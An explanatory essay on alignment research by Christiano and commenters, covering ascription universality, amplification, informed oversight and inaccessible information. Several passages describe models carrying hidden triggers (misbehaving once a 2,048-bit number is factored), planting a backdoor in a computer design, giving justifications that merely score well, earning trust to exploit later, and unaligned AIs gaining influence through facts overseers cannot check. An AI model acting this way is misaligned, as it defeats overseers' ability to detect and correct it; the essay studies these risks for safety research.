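Christiano had already accepted that amplification could run the same search as the unaligned AI it competes with. Universality is more demanding, because the overseer also has to extract what the computation produced by that search knows about each new case.

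### Four kinds of reasoning

Christiano considers four kinds of computation to see whether HCH could do this, in a discussion he calls extremely informal. In three of them, C searches for a program *f* that correctly answers a set of old questions, then uses *f* to answer new ones. HCH also has access to the old questions and their answers.

The easiest kind is deduction. Suppose *f* predicts how hands of poker will turn out from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". The people in HCH can follow each step, so they can calculate how probable the past results would be if the rules were true. Say they initially give the rule about Bob odds of 1 to 999, and each of 20 past hands is twice as probable if the rule is true as if it is false. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, the odds rise to roughly 1,050 to 1 in favour. They can then apply the rule to a new hand and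 reach every belief that *f* reaches. This argument holds if *f* reasons in terms that people know.

A physical model is harder. If *f* simulates physics and predicts well, Bayes' rule supports the simulation in the same way, and HCH can run it too. But suppose *f* simulates, atom by atom, a room containing Alice and Bob. The simulation arguably contains a great deal of information about them, but HCH has only a list of atoms. To find out whether Alice is leaving, HCH needs a "bridging" hypothesis that connects the atoms to things people have words for. HCH could search for such hypotheses and keep the ones that explain facts it already has. For example, the hypothesis that certain atoms are Alice gains support if those atoms move towards the door at the times people saw her leave.

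That is a sketch of how HCH could recognise a good bridging hypothesis, but HCH would still have to find one. Christiano only hopes that finding it would take little more work than finding the physics. He reasons that physics which explains many everyday facts must already encode part of its connection to them.

His example of alien reasoning is a program that fills in a table of numbers. Each row and each column stands for a yes-or-no property of the world, and the entry in row *i* and column *j* is meant to be the probability that properties *i* and *j* both hold. Known facts restrict the entries. If property *i* certainly holds, the probability that *i* and *j* both hold must equal the probability that *j* holds. The table must also be positive semidefinite, which means that the average it implies for the square of any weighted sum of the properties is at least zero. *f* picks the table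 with the largest log-determinant among those that satisfy these constraints. It then outputs a single entry as its forecast of whether, say, the stock market will rise today.

A very small table makes this less mysterious. Let one row stand for something certain and another for a rise in the market, with an unknown probability *p*. The determinant is *p* − *p*², which is largest when *p* is 1/2, so with nothing to go on *f* forecasts 50%. Now add a row for a cut in interest rates, with probability *q*, and suppose that a cut would guarantee a rise. The determinant becomes

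(1 − *p*)(*p* − *q*)*q*

which is largest when *p* is 2/3 and *q* is 1/3. The program outputs only the 2/3. But its table also contains a probability of 1/3 for the interest-rate cut, and if *f*'s record is a reason to believe that figure, HCH has to know it as well.

The table's rows have no labels. Christiano can give a kind of argument that such a table would tend to be accurate, but he doesn't think HCH could count on it. Finding the argument might be much harder than finding *f*, a version people could follow might be much longer than *f*, and many good methods probably have no such argument. HCH would have to learn from *f*'s success alone what the rows mean and whether to believe the entries.

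It would then have two explanations to choose between. One is that filling in the table under these constraints just happens to produce good forecasts. The other is that the rows really stand for those properties, and the world tends to be the way that tables with large determinants describe it. Christiano hopes the second explanation is simpler, because it accounts for both the constraints that *f* obeys and the success of its forecasts.

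This is the weakest step in his argument. Both explanations fit the past forecasts equally well, so the choice depends on which is simpler. Suppose each extra binary digit in an explanation's description halves its initial probability, and the explanation that gives the rows their meaning is ten digits longer than the other. HCH will then favour the shorter one by 1,024 to 1, and more forecasts of the same sort won't change those odds. Christiano called the discussion pretty speculative and had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that really applied to it.

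The remaining kind is self-improvement, in which C contains a program *f* that designs a new way of reasoning, *g*, and adopts it with little or no testing. There may then be no track record to learn from. Christiano argues that an outsider trusts *g* only because *f* has good reasons to expect it to work. If HCH already dominates *f*, it knows those reasons and can approach *g* from a slightly better starting point. This could extend universality from one system to its successor, but it can't provide universality in the first place, and *f* may itself work for no reason anybody can find. Christiano was tentatively optimistic about agents that design agents, and much more worried about opaque computations that "just work".

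Even if HCH or debate were universal with perfect optimisation, developers would still need a version they could train. Christiano suggested training debaters jointly with the network, or giving HCH tools for inspecting the network's internals. He didn't think any of his suggestions would be universal without further ideas.

### Catching what a model is up to

Being smarter than a model isn't enough to oversee it. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent that rewards a weaker one according to how good its actions seem. If the overseer's estimate of every action is at least as good as the weaker agent's own, the weaker agent gets the most reward by doing the job as well as possible. But an overseer who is more capable in general may still have a worse estimate of a particular action. Suppose a model writes a story and copies the best passages from an obscure book. The overseer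 would penalize the plagiarism if she detected it, but she lacks the model's information about which book it used, and she can't search them all.

A universal overseer would know about the book because the model does. Let U(*a*) be how good an action *a* really is, and let her reward for it be 𝔼ᴬ[U(*a*)], her best estimate. If the model picks whichever action earns more and it picks *a*₁ over *a*₂, then her estimate for *a*₁ must be higher. Putting X = U(*a*₁) − U(*a*₂) into the dominance condition gives

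𝔼[U(*a*₁) − U(*a*₂) | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[U(*a*₁) − U(*a*₂)] | Φ] > 0

The developers, whose viewpoint is 𝔼, should therefore also expect *a*₁ to be better, whatever Φ they learn about the beliefs of the overseer and the model. Suppose the plagiarised story looks like a 9 but deserves a 2, and an original one deserves a 6. The overseer will reward the plagiarised story over the original one unless they know about the book.

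This argument assumes that after training ends, the model keeps choosing what the overseer would reward. But a model might have learned to behave well only until somebody factors a certain 2,048-bit number. It needn't have any current plan to misbehave, so an overseer who knows everything the model currently knows could still miss the danger.

In the discussion under his post, Christiano gave the example of a model that proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor. If the backdoor is going to work, a universal A[C] will know about it. The model could still beat A by luck if it acted on an assumption that A considers silly but that turns out to be true. Universality means only that nobody should expect the model to have an advantage.

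To explain how the overseer would get this knowledge, *Paul's research agenda FAQ* compares her to a boss grilling an employee about a report. Training includes thorough evaluations at random, in which the model has to justify its actions to any level of detail, with a severe penalty for justifications that seem subversive. This works only as well as the justifications match the model's real reasoning, and a model that gives whatever answers score best would have good justifications ready. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, also regard honesty as hard to train, especially when the questions are about things hidden from the person asking.

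A deceptive system might also contain no beliefs to find. *Nuances with ascription universality* (Hubinger, 2019) imagines replacing such a system with a table of everything it would have output. The table produces the same harmful actions but does no thinking, so someone who looked only at its inner workings could conclude that nothing is hidden. Real networks aren't giant tables, but Hubinger thought distillation could produce something similar if a powerful amplified system put harmful responses into the model it trains.

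Christiano replied that the table itself is easy to dominate, and that the overseer should aim to dominate the training process that produced it. This deals with the example but makes her job much bigger. As Hubinger pointed out, a perfectly transparent model might not be enough if its training were opaque.

Hubinger had also defined universality differently, as a property of a single system whose stated beliefs contain as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. A forum question, *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* (2019), tests this definition on a light-sensitive streetlight. By switching on, the streetlight in effect reports that it's dark, and no other interpretation of it yields more information. It would therefore count as universal, even though it couldn't oversee anything. The post's best guess was that Hubinger's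 version describes the system under oversight. That seems right, since a trained model mainly needs to report what it knows, while an overseer also needs to know a lot. Christiano thought Hubinger's approach was probably better in the long run, though harder to use for his own arguments.

### Ramanujan's results and Ramanujan's intuition

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu (2019) doubted that HCH could dominate an AI theorem-prover that reasoned the way Ramanujan did. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, almost all of which other mathematicians have since proved. He credited his insight to a family goddess. Zhu accepted that explicit, verbal steps are enough to check the results, but saw no reason to think they could reproduce the intuition Ramanujan used to find them. Zhu knew of no later mathematician who reasoned in Ramanujan's style.

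People can check a result without rediscovering it. OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* presents results that an internal model obtained, including an improved bound on how densely spheres can fill a high-dimensional space. A mathematician can check a proof line by line and become sure of the theorem without learning what led the model to it.

Universality doesn't quite require HCH to replicate the theorem-prover's intuition, though Zhu assumed, "perhaps erroneously", that it does. If the theorem-prover has been right about 990 of its last 1,000 claims, HCH can consult it and trust its next claim on that basis. HCH has to do more only if the intuition also implies things that nobody can check against past results.

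Suppose the prover's intuition favours a conjecture that nobody can prove or refute. HCH then has to weigh the hypothesis that the prover's claims are true against the hypothesis that they are true only where someone can check them. The first starts with an advantage because it is simpler. One reader worried that the second could still end up with a probability near 50%, which is far too high for a system that relies on such judgments repeatedly. Even with a 1% risk of error in each judgment, the chance of making no mistakes in a hundred independent judgments would be only 37%. An occasional false claim in mathematics probably wouldn't be a catastrophe, but a prover that makes true claims to earn trust it will later exploit would be dangerous, and nobody could detect that intention from its past claims.

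Ramanujan may also have been less mysterious than the stories suggest. Zhu quotes one about a street with houses numbered 1 to *n*, in which the house numbers on one side of house *x* add up to the same total as those on the other. The puzzle is to find *n* and *x* for a street of between 50 and 500 houses. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction that solved the whole class of such problems, and explained only that he had known the answer would be a continued fraction. But the condition simplifies to *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2, and writing *m* for 2*n* + 1 turns it into

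*m*² − 8*x*² = 1

This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians routinely solve with continued fractions. The solutions include streets of 8, 49 and 288 houses, so here *n* is 288 and *x* is 204. An expert could plausibly see the connection within a minute. Bruce Berndt, who proved the theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step. That makes Ramanujan a poor example of reasoning with no explanation, but a theorem-prover trained on results alone might be a better example.

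### The price of reverse engineering

A commenter on Zhu's post guessed that HCH would have to work out how and why the theorem-prover functions, and then reason in the same way. This seemed possible to the commenter, but perhaps not with only a constant multiple of the prover's compute. For example, the prover might guide its search with approximate probabilities for unproved statements, and HCH might need a good theory of such probabilities before it could understand the prover.

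The difference could decide whether the method is competitive. Suppose one run of a model takes a million steps, and the overseer inspects one run in every thousand. If understanding a run takes three times as many steps as the run itself, inspection adds 0.3% to the total computation. If it takes the square of the number of steps, each inspection takes a trillion steps, and inspection uses 1,000 times as much computation as all the runs together. Christiano considered even a tenfold slowdown almost totally doomed.

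HCH could instead reject any computation that it can't understand within its budget. The commenter mentioned this option but didn't think Christiano was arguing for it. Rejecting these computations might be safe, but the aligned system would lose whatever they could do, which is the kind of loss predicted in the objection from search.

The commenter also suspected that an overseer who understands everything about a model during training is really programming it by hand in small steps, which would be slow and unlikely to keep up with training that nobody has to understand. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, is a counterexample. A standard formula finds the best line through 10,000 points instantly, while choosing it by eye would take far more work, yet the line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks. The overseer also needs to know only which facts a model has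 learned, not how every part of it works. But nobody has shown that a large network's knowledge is nearly as easy to extract as a regression line's.

### Whose trust counts

Because dominance is about whom 𝔼 would trust, A has to know every fact that 𝔼 knows. If the mayor thinks of a random number and X is that number, no inspector can satisfy the condition. In the comments on Christiano's post, a reader proposed a weaker condition, on which the mayor may know things the inspector doesn't. Once she has heard the inspector's estimate, further information about what the inspector and the contractor believe just mustn't change her own:

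𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

This weaker condition handles the random number but fails when two people's knowledge combines. Suppose the inspector knows that repairs to one bridge would cost nothing and repairs to another would cost $10 million. Only the mayor knows which of the two a new road will cross. Let X be the cost of repairing the bridge on the route. The inspector's estimate of X is $5 million, and the mayor can't do much better if she hears only that figure. If she then hears the inspector's estimate for each bridge, she knows X. The condition therefore fails, even though the inspector knows everything there is to know about the bridges.

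A debate judged by Christiano might therefore be universal from his own viewpoint, but one judged by Alice can't be, unless he believes she knows everything he does. Christiano didn't see this as a serious problem by itself. Google's engineers might conclude that their AI serves its users reasonably well, and a user with different beliefs might disagree, as with any other product.

The version of IDA in which each person sees only small inputs is harder to fit in because it shuts out some of what people know. The tree therefore isn't universal from the viewpoint of anyone who has that knowledge. Developers would have to evaluate it from the viewpoint of someone who knows less, and one reader asked why anybody should trust that viewpoint. Christiano replied that he would be pretty happy to learn that someone who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to yield good outcomes. He said the AI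 might cause a disaster that a chemist would have foreseen, but on the whole he wouldn't expect a safety problem. The comparison is reassuring if the missing knowledge is confined to one subject, but less so if people lose the ability to notice when an argument is manipulating them.

𝔼 can also be mistaken. If both bridge tests are really coin tosses but the mayor thinks they are 80% reliable, the inspector still satisfies the condition, and a bridge that passes both tests has only a 50% chance of being sound. Christiano accepts that universality doesn't guarantee a good outcome. He argues that people worry about AI because they expect something bad to happen, so a technique deals with the original problem if it removes the reason for that expectation, though people may later find other reasons to worry.

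The condition offers some protection against mistakes, because Φ includes what C believes. If the mayor thinks the contractor might have discovered that the tests are worthless while the inspector hasn't, then some information would make her side with the contractor, so the inspector doesn't dominate him. The condition doesn't protect against mistakes that 𝔼 doesn't suspect C of having noticed, and a very capable model may notice many of those. Christiano hoped for a better definition that would do without 𝔼 and specify directly when a belief is justified, but he called this a hard problem on which philosophers had not made the progress he would need.

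### Reading beliefs off behaviour

Another commenter objected that an observer can't deduce beliefs from outputs, and claimed to have shown earlier that the same is true of preferences, even if the observer favours simple explanations. A chess program that gives away its queen may be trying to win and have misjudged the position, or it may be trying to lose and have judged it perfectly. The observer has to decide in advance how irrational the program is, and so in effect chooses its beliefs.

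Christiano's definition is meant to avoid this choice. He doesn't assume there is a fact about what a system really believes, and A has to dominate the chess program on both readings. He doesn't mind if someone ascribes opinions about what will please God to a program that adds numbers, because arbitrary beliefs aren't hard to dominate. Beliefs are hard to dominate only because of the work a computation does to make them accurate.

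This answers the objection, but it depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". Someone could say that a program applying the rules of arithmetic believes every theorem that follows from them, and no overseer could know all those theorems. Under a stricter standard, a harmful plan spread thinly across a network might not count as a belief, so A wouldn't have to know about it. Christiano called this the biggest source of informality in his definition and had only examples to mark the boundary. For the simulated room, he assumed that the atoms could reasonably be interpreted as containing beliefs about Alice and Bob.

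## What inaccessible information is and why lacking it could cost influence

An overseer who isn't universal will miss some of what their model has learned. Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, asked which facts the overseer would miss and why that could be dangerous. His example is a model that predicts what a woman named Alice will say next. What she will say is accessible information, because developers can train the model by comparing its predictions with what she then says. A model that predicts well may also have a detailed representation of her thoughts, but what she is thinking is inaccessible, because developers have nothing to compare that representation with.

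### Checking and transfer

Information is accessible if people can check it directly, perhaps with the help of other accessible information, or if they can get it by transfer. Transfer happens when the simplest model that provides some accessible information also provides something else. For example, a model trained to predict the next minute, hour or day might also be right about the next month. Accessible information is the smallest set closed under checking and transfer, and everything outside it is inaccessible.

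"Closed" means that anything reached from the set by checking or transfer is also in the set. A harbour master can measure the tide every day, so tomorrow's tide is accessible. If the simplest model that predicts it is a good account of how the moon and sun move the sea, that model will also predict next year's tides, which makes them accessible by transfer. The harbour master can then use those predictions to check whether a certain ship could enter the harbour next June, so that is accessible too.

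The set must be the smallest one so that it excludes facts that support only each other. For example, someone who trusted Alice's diary could use it to check whether she is sincere, and someone sure of her sincerity could trust the diary. Neither fact belongs in the set unless something already in it supports one of them.

Direct checking is a matter of degree, and Christiano counts anything developers can test even once during training as checkable. They can run a randomised experiment to find out roughly how Alice would respond to an offer, but not how she would have responded in circumstances that no experiment can create.

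The table sorts eight questions, most of them based on his examples.

| Question | Can people check the answer? | Could they get it by transfer? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will Alice say next? | Yes, by waiting | Not needed | Accessible |
| What is Alice thinking? | No | Unlikely | Probably inaccessible |
| What does a bank statement show? | Yes, by reading it | Not needed | Accessible |
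| Who really controls the money? | Only in part | Unclear | Probably inaccessible |
| How warm will next summer be? | Not before training ends | Possibly, from shorter forecasts | Unclear |
| How heavy is Neptune? | Yes, from its moon's orbit | Possibly, for people who don't know the law of gravity | Accessible |
| Will this code be hard to maintain? | Only in part, and later | Unclear | Largely inaccessible |
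| Is a convincing argument also correct? | If it is short enough | Unclear | Depends on the argument |

Next summer's weather is a borderline case. A forecaster can test a method on old records, for example by using data up to 1990 to predict the summer of 1991. But old records don't show how well the method works once conditions have changed. Christiano calls this sort of transfer from past to future "kind of dicey" and doesn't know whether long-range predictions are accessible.

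He is more pessimistic about Alice's thoughts. A model of her speech may already compute almost everything needed to infer what she thinks, but modeling her speech doesn't require describing her thoughts in words that people understand. Producing those descriptions takes extra machinery, and developers have no correct descriptions to train it on. He expects this machinery, the "last mile", to be missing in many cases.

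Scientific theories also go beyond what anyone can observe. Physicists infer electrons from how larger objects behave, and sometimes the only argument for a theory is that its predictions have been right so far. This doesn't worry Christiano much, because scientific hypotheses are usually very simple. He is more worried about something like intuition. A programmer who feels that some code will be hard to maintain may be able to say little in support except that her feelings about code have usually been right. Her feelings come from years of experience, as does a physicist's sense that one approach to a problem will get messy.

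### Facts a model lacks or hides

A model can also fail to report a fact because it never learned it. In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint (2020) imagined a world with machine learning but without Newton's mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts them accurately. Flint presumed that the network had in some sense discovered Newton's laws, because he thought they were surely the most compact way to predict so far ahead. The laws would then be inaccessible, because nobody could read them off the network's millions of weights. One commenter found this presumption unrealistic and pointed out that people in ancient times could predict the positions of stars.

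Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran an experiment very close to this story. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of orbits. It predicted positions in solar systems outside its training data with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further on 1% of the true gravitational forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly.

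In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described the network's force predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of one body's mass and not on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, velocities and positions, the same search found the correct law every time.

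So this network seems to have given no account of gravity because it hadn't learned one. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the problem to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins that the network initially treated as unrelated, and it never learned accurately which bins were close together. Without accurate distances, it could hardly work out forces. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. A network given a long stretch of the orbit then fitted an ellipse to it, as Kepler did. One given only the most recent positions developed a representation of the forces, as in Newton's theory.

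Accurate predictions therefore don't show which facts a model has learned. The researchers could check only because they could calculate the true forces themselves. If a model gives poor answers about what Alice is thinking, developers can't tell whether the model lacks the information or they have failed to extract it.

Concealment is also different from inaccessibility. If a model claims that 17 × 23 is 401, anyone can multiply and get 391. The right answer is accessible even if the model knows it and hides it, and developers can penalise the mistake. Alice's thoughts would be inaccessible even if the model had no tendency to deceive anyone. The two problems become hard to separate when a model gives misleading answers to questions that nobody can check.

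Christiano's definition also counts facts that nobody could know as inaccessible, such as the contents of a letter that burned before anyone but its author, now dead, had read it. Lacking these facts is no disadvantage, since no competitor has them either. The danger comes from inaccessible information that a model has and can use. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, written later under Hubinger's guidance, accordingly presents the problem as extracting a model's internal information. One reader added that some questions may have no unique answer. If Alice is conflicted about something, there may be no fact about what she "really" thinks, and this reader would rather have an AI that gives a useful answer than one that looks for such a fact.

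### Correct answers that nobody can confirm

Another reader objected to counting transfer as access, because the simplest model that answers checkable questions correctly might give false or misleading answers to the others, for instance by saying whatever will satisfy its trainer. Christiano replied that a model makes Neptune's weight accessible only if it transfers to the correct weight, or at least gives answers that are real evidence about it. A model that transfers to saying Neptune weighs 100 kilograms doesn't meet that condition.

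He also offered a more formal version. Let *w* be the real world, and treat each question as a function *f*, so that *f*(*w*) is the true answer. A function *f*\* is accessible if people can check a claimed value for it, given the accessible functions they already have. It is also accessible if there is some way R of encoding functions as inputs, and some input *r*\*, such that the simplest program P with

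P(R(*f*)) = *f*(*w*) for every accessible *f*

also gives

P(*r*\*) = *f*\*(*w*)

In the harbour, *f* might be the height of the tide on a particular day and R(*f*) the number of that day. Suppose the harbour master can check the heights for days 1 to 365, and the simplest program that gets those heights right calculates the pull of the moon and sun. Entering 730 then gives the correct height two years from the start, so that height is accessible. A program that predicts Alice's words might calculate her thoughts to do so, but there may be no input that makes it print them.

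Christiano warned that this version was "more formal but less correct". One difficulty is that *f*\*(*w*) has a single value, because there is only one real world. If the true answer to "Is Alice happy?" is yes, then any input for which P outputs "yes" satisfies the condition, even a question about the tide. The formula omits the requirement that the answer be evidence about Alice.

The reader accepted that transfer had to be correct but still didn't see how this would help. Without some strong guarantee, people couldn't tell which of the answers they got by transfer were correct, so they would have to treat them all as suspect. This seems right for an overseer who has to decide whether to trust a report.

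But a correct answer can matter even if nobody can confirm it. As the same reader noted, if many people used transfer without verifying the results, those whose values happened to transfer correctly would have an advantage. An AI that has learned to pursue a distant goal can do so effectively even if nobody has verified its estimates. Christiano's definition is more useful for comparing what different AIs can pursue than for deciding what an overseer should believe.

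### Why people can't leave the hidden facts alone

Christiano argues that inaccessible information becomes dangerous when three conditions are met: people care about inaccessible facts, agents who can't use those facts lose out to agents who can, and some AI systems use them to gain influence.

Most people would say they care about some of these facts. They want others to be happy, not just to smile for the cameras, and they want society to reach the right moral conclusions, not just to believe it has. Much of the future may also take place inside computers or very far away, where outward signs are a poor guide to what is happening and someone may be manipulating them. A person who wanted only a long life would not need these facts if life expectancy were accessible, because an AI could choose whatever maximised it.

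People might still avoid having to judge the distant future by using AI to acquire resources and stay safe now, then deciding later what they want. Christiano examined this hope in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a proof that, in certain games, the second player can't have a winning strategy because the first player could adopt it and win instead.

Applied to AI, the assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If people form 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, all 100 parties should finish with equal influence, which leaves people with 99% of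 the total. Many strategies look easy to copy. If an unaligned AI finds a way to make money, an aligned AI can do the same thing and pay the money into a different account.

Christiano listed eleven ways this could fail. An AI that doesn't need people could threaten to release a plague, and people can't copy that threat because they would be among the victims. A small minority could demand half of everything by threatening to destroy the world. The minority might also save more. If the AI spends all of its 1% on influencing the future and people spend only a tenth of their 99%, the AI's share of that spending is 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%. He concluded that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to be a starting point for studying the failures. He thought the most important failure would be that people can build smart AIs but can't align them.

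The concept of inaccessible information describes that failure more precisely. For an unaligned AI's plan A, there may be a plan A\* that would serve people just as well in the long term without disadvantaging them in the meantime. But they can follow A\* only if they can recognise it. The fact that A leads to lots of paperclips (a stock example of a goal nobody would choose) might be accessible while the fact that A\* leads to human flourishing is not.

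Wei Dai had raised a related problem in the discussion of strategy-stealing. People make mistakes about what serves their own goals, and they may be unable to copy a complex or subtle strategy because they don't understand it. An AI that respects their mistakes will do worse than one that pursues their real goals directly. Christiano replied that the AI would serve what people would prefer on reflection, including acquiring influence they can use later. In 2020 a reader asked whether those preferences might be inaccessible. Christiano agreed that they might, because they depend on how good the current situation actually is.

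### The company that trusts only its tests

People who put off deciding what they ultimately want still need to know how they are doing. Christiano suggests they would need to ask which plan would put them "in an actually good position next year". To show what happens if they can use only accessible measures, he imagines a company run entirely by A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each customer one of two versions of something and keeps the version that scores better.

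This company would sacrifice everything its tests don't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, it would lose its customers' goodwill, research would stop, and regulators would turn against it. Suppose each winning change adds $10,000 a year in sales but causes $15,000 a year of extra programming work, which no test connects to the change. After 20 such changes, the measured gain would be $200,000 a year, but the company would be $100,000 a year worse off than before.

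Someone who instead tracks her total money can directly check only what her bank statement shows. She cares about who controls the account and what would happen if she tried to spend the money, and in a world with many capable AIs, the statement might not reflect either. She can also increase the balance in ways that harm her without her noticing, such as by alienating an ally or leaking something important, and competitors may hide such harms to tempt her into bad deals.

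Christiano calls the company example an intuition pump, and real companies give some reason to doubt how far it generalizes. They already rely on managers whose judgment nobody can fully check, and many hidden costs eventually show up in the accounts as programmers miss deadlines and customers leave. Christiano notes in his post on strategy-stealing that an exclusive focus on short-term measures tends to correct itself over the very long run. But the disadvantage is serious if a rival sees the costs much earlier, or if the damage is permanent by the time it shows. He expects hidden information to matter even more in cybersecurity, biology, finance and manipulating people than in ordinary business, but he doesn't estimate how much more.

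### One particular goal or any goal at all

Lacking inaccessible information is a missed opportunity, and it becomes a danger if some AI can use that information to pursue an ambitious goal that conflicts with what people want. The AI can do this without reporting the information to anyone, because it only needs to use the information in choosing what to do, and it learned the information for that purpose.

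For this to happen, some long-term goal that benefits from influence has to be accessible. Christiano suggests that a model that accurately predicts its total reward over the next 50 minutes might also predict it over the next 50 years. Even if its reward predictions don't extend that far, the model might be able to predict some other quantity that its internal representation makes easy to predict. A model with the skills for long-term planning will probably use them somehow in situations far from its training, although not necessarily for any purpose its developers intended.

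This creates what he calls the key asymmetry. People can use AI to optimise for flourishing only if one particular quantity, how well things are going for them, is accessible, whereas danger requires only that some quantity be accessible. Suppose there are 100 long-term goals that an AI might pursue, each with an independent 5% chance of being accessible. The goal people care about then has a 5% chance of being accessible, while the chance that at least one of the 100 is accessible is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

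That calculation depends heavily on the goals being independent. If models either transfer to long periods of time in general or don't, then either all the goals become accessible or none do, and both chances are 5%. The asymmetry is strong only if human flourishing is harder to access than other goals for a reason specific to it. It plausibly is, because it depends on people's experiences and on moral questions they haven't settled, whereas a running total of reward is a number in a computer.

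It also doesn't follow that anyone would build an AI with one of the accessible goals, deliberately or by accident. Christiano leaves that question, and how bad the result would be, to a separate discussion. He says only that there is a real problem, of undetermined size, once people care about inaccessible facts, need them to compete, and face AIs that can use them.

In his post on strategy-stealing, Christiano points out that people who hold most of the world's resources can stop a minority from doing something bad, as well as copy its strategy. This helps if they can see what the minority is doing. If the minority's plan depends on facts they can't access, such as whether their computers are compromised, they may not know there is anything to stop.

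### Christiano's verdict on amplification

Christiano did not think it very plausible that amplification or debate alone could be a scalable solution to alignment. He expected them eventually to run into "some inaccessible knowledge that is never produced by amplification", and so never reaches the models trained by distillation. The gap between accessible and inaccessible knowledge is a concrete case of the obstruction he defined in 2016.

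When a reader asked for examples of such knowledge, Christiano described someone who wants to know which action would leave her best placed to do well in the long run. An overseer can split this question into smaller ones, such as which technologies are valuable, what the political situation is, and whether anyone is manipulating her or her surroundings. But the answers may depend on features inside a model that are supported only by trial and error. She can't check the model's answers about these features, and a model that answers checkable questions correctly may not answer these correctly. Splitting the question further doesn't help if every branch ends in a judgment she can't check.

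He also said the difficulty is not specific to amplification. He knew of no approach that made progress on it, at least in theory, and thought it might be the hard core of alignment. Amplification did address some of the most obvious obstacles, such as AIs being faster, larger or more experienced than the people overseeing them. In 2020 he still considered it "by far our best concrete alignment strategy to scale up", and he saw big advantages in starting. But he thought there was a significant chance that people would eventually need ideas that look totally different from amplification and debate.

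When asked whether he had become more pessimistic, he said no. He had written the post to identify the hard cases for iterated amplification, which he suspected would be hard for other strategies too.

### If reasoning transfers

Rohin Shah, who summarised the post in his *Alignment Newsletter* that month, found the idea important but "deceptively hard to reason about". He often thinks about solving alignment by approximating what a person would say after thinking for a long time. That answer is at least somewhat accessible, and the approach works if human reasoning keeps giving good results over much longer periods than anyone has tested. Shah thought AI systems were reasonably likely to inherit this property. The main risk would then be that an AI applies good reasoning to the wrong goal, which is the familiar problem of getting it to try to do what its users want.

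This would make the problem considerably smaller wherever the needed knowledge comes from reasoning, but it would help less with the programmer's feeling that some code will be hard to maintain. She didn't get that feeling by reasoning, and thinking for longer may not turn it into an argument. An AI with the right goal could act on such a feeling, but its overseer would have to trust that the goal was right, and the AI's intentions are probably among the things the overseer can't check.

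### If the trade-off is unavoidable

A later reviewer of the post argued that amplification puts an AI at a disadvantage even if all goes well. A paperclip maximiser can use everything it knows to work out how to make more paperclips. An AI trained by imitation amplification works out what a person would come up with after considering the problem for a certain time, which is only a stand-in for what people want, and this extra step lowers its performance. Christiano seemed to hope that a way to unlock inaccessible information would remove the disadvantage. The reviewer thought there was probably an inherent trade-off between safety and performance, in which case any method of unlocking the information would either open up a new kind of attack or bring a new disadvantage.

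The reviewer gave no proof that the trade-off exists, and the detour is clearer for imitation than for models that learn from reward. But if the reviewer is right, aligned systems would have to win some way other than by keeping up indefinitely. The reviewer hoped for a period in which people could run aligned superhuman AIs and set up defences before anyone runs an unaligned AI powerful enough to transform the world. That plan doesn't require equal performance, but it does require someone to secure a head start.

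### Measuring resources without knowing the goal

Another reader thought part of the problem might be fairly easy. People don't know their ultimate goals, but they could measure how useful a situation would be for goals in general. For each of many possible goals, an AI would estimate how well a person could achieve it from that situation if she tried as hard as possible, and then average the estimates. The reader called the result average optimal value.

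Suppose there are ten possible goals, one of which is to paint houses blue. A warehouse full of blue paint lets someone achieve that goal completely but gets her only 10% of the way to each of the others, so its average is (1 + 9 × 0.1)/10, or 19%. A sum of money that gets her 90% of the way to every goal has an average of 90%. The money scores higher on this measure, and no one has to say what it's for. Ruined code and lost goodwill would also lower the A/B-test company's score, since they make almost any goal harder to achieve.

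The proposer conceded that average optimal value is inaccessible, though less so than a person's true moral values. Nobody can observe how well a person would have done at goals they never pursue. Christiano agreed that access to this quantity would be progress and asked how anyone would get it. He also thought that a general measure of usefulness may give too little weight to people's need to stay safe and keep their thinking free from manipulation while they decide what they want.

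### Flint's case against relying on search

Flint drew a broader conclusion from Christiano's post. Machine learning searches for a policy that scores well, and hardly anything else is made this way. It would be surprising to find a chopstick factory where one department made chopsticks of random shapes and another inspected them and sent back only a score. This search depends on the scoring, and Christiano had shown that nobody knows how to score a model's honesty about facts that nobody can check. Flint found this a general and compelling argument against relying on search, and concluded that people have to look inside a model and understand how it works.

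Christiano had described MIRI's approach to the problem as despair plus the hope of finding another way to produce powerful AI. Flint thought this was an odd way to describe design, which has produced aeroplanes, railways and toothbrushes. Christiano answered that, in AI, search was beating design by a wide margin. He was most optimistic about a future in which AI systems do the designing, because design could then also benefit from large amounts of computing power. He saw his own job as preparing for the case in which search wins, and said he would switch to design if making search safe began to seem hopeless enough.

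In practice, people combine the two. A commenter described AlphaZero as a hybrid because people designed the tree search and training produced the network that guides it. The orbit experiments are a small example too. Liu and colleagues limited how far back the network could look, and training then found a representation of the forces. However, they knew that Newton's law needs only the most recent positions, and nobody has that kind of guidance for undiscovered laws. They do argue that the restriction is simple and general and contains little of the law itself.

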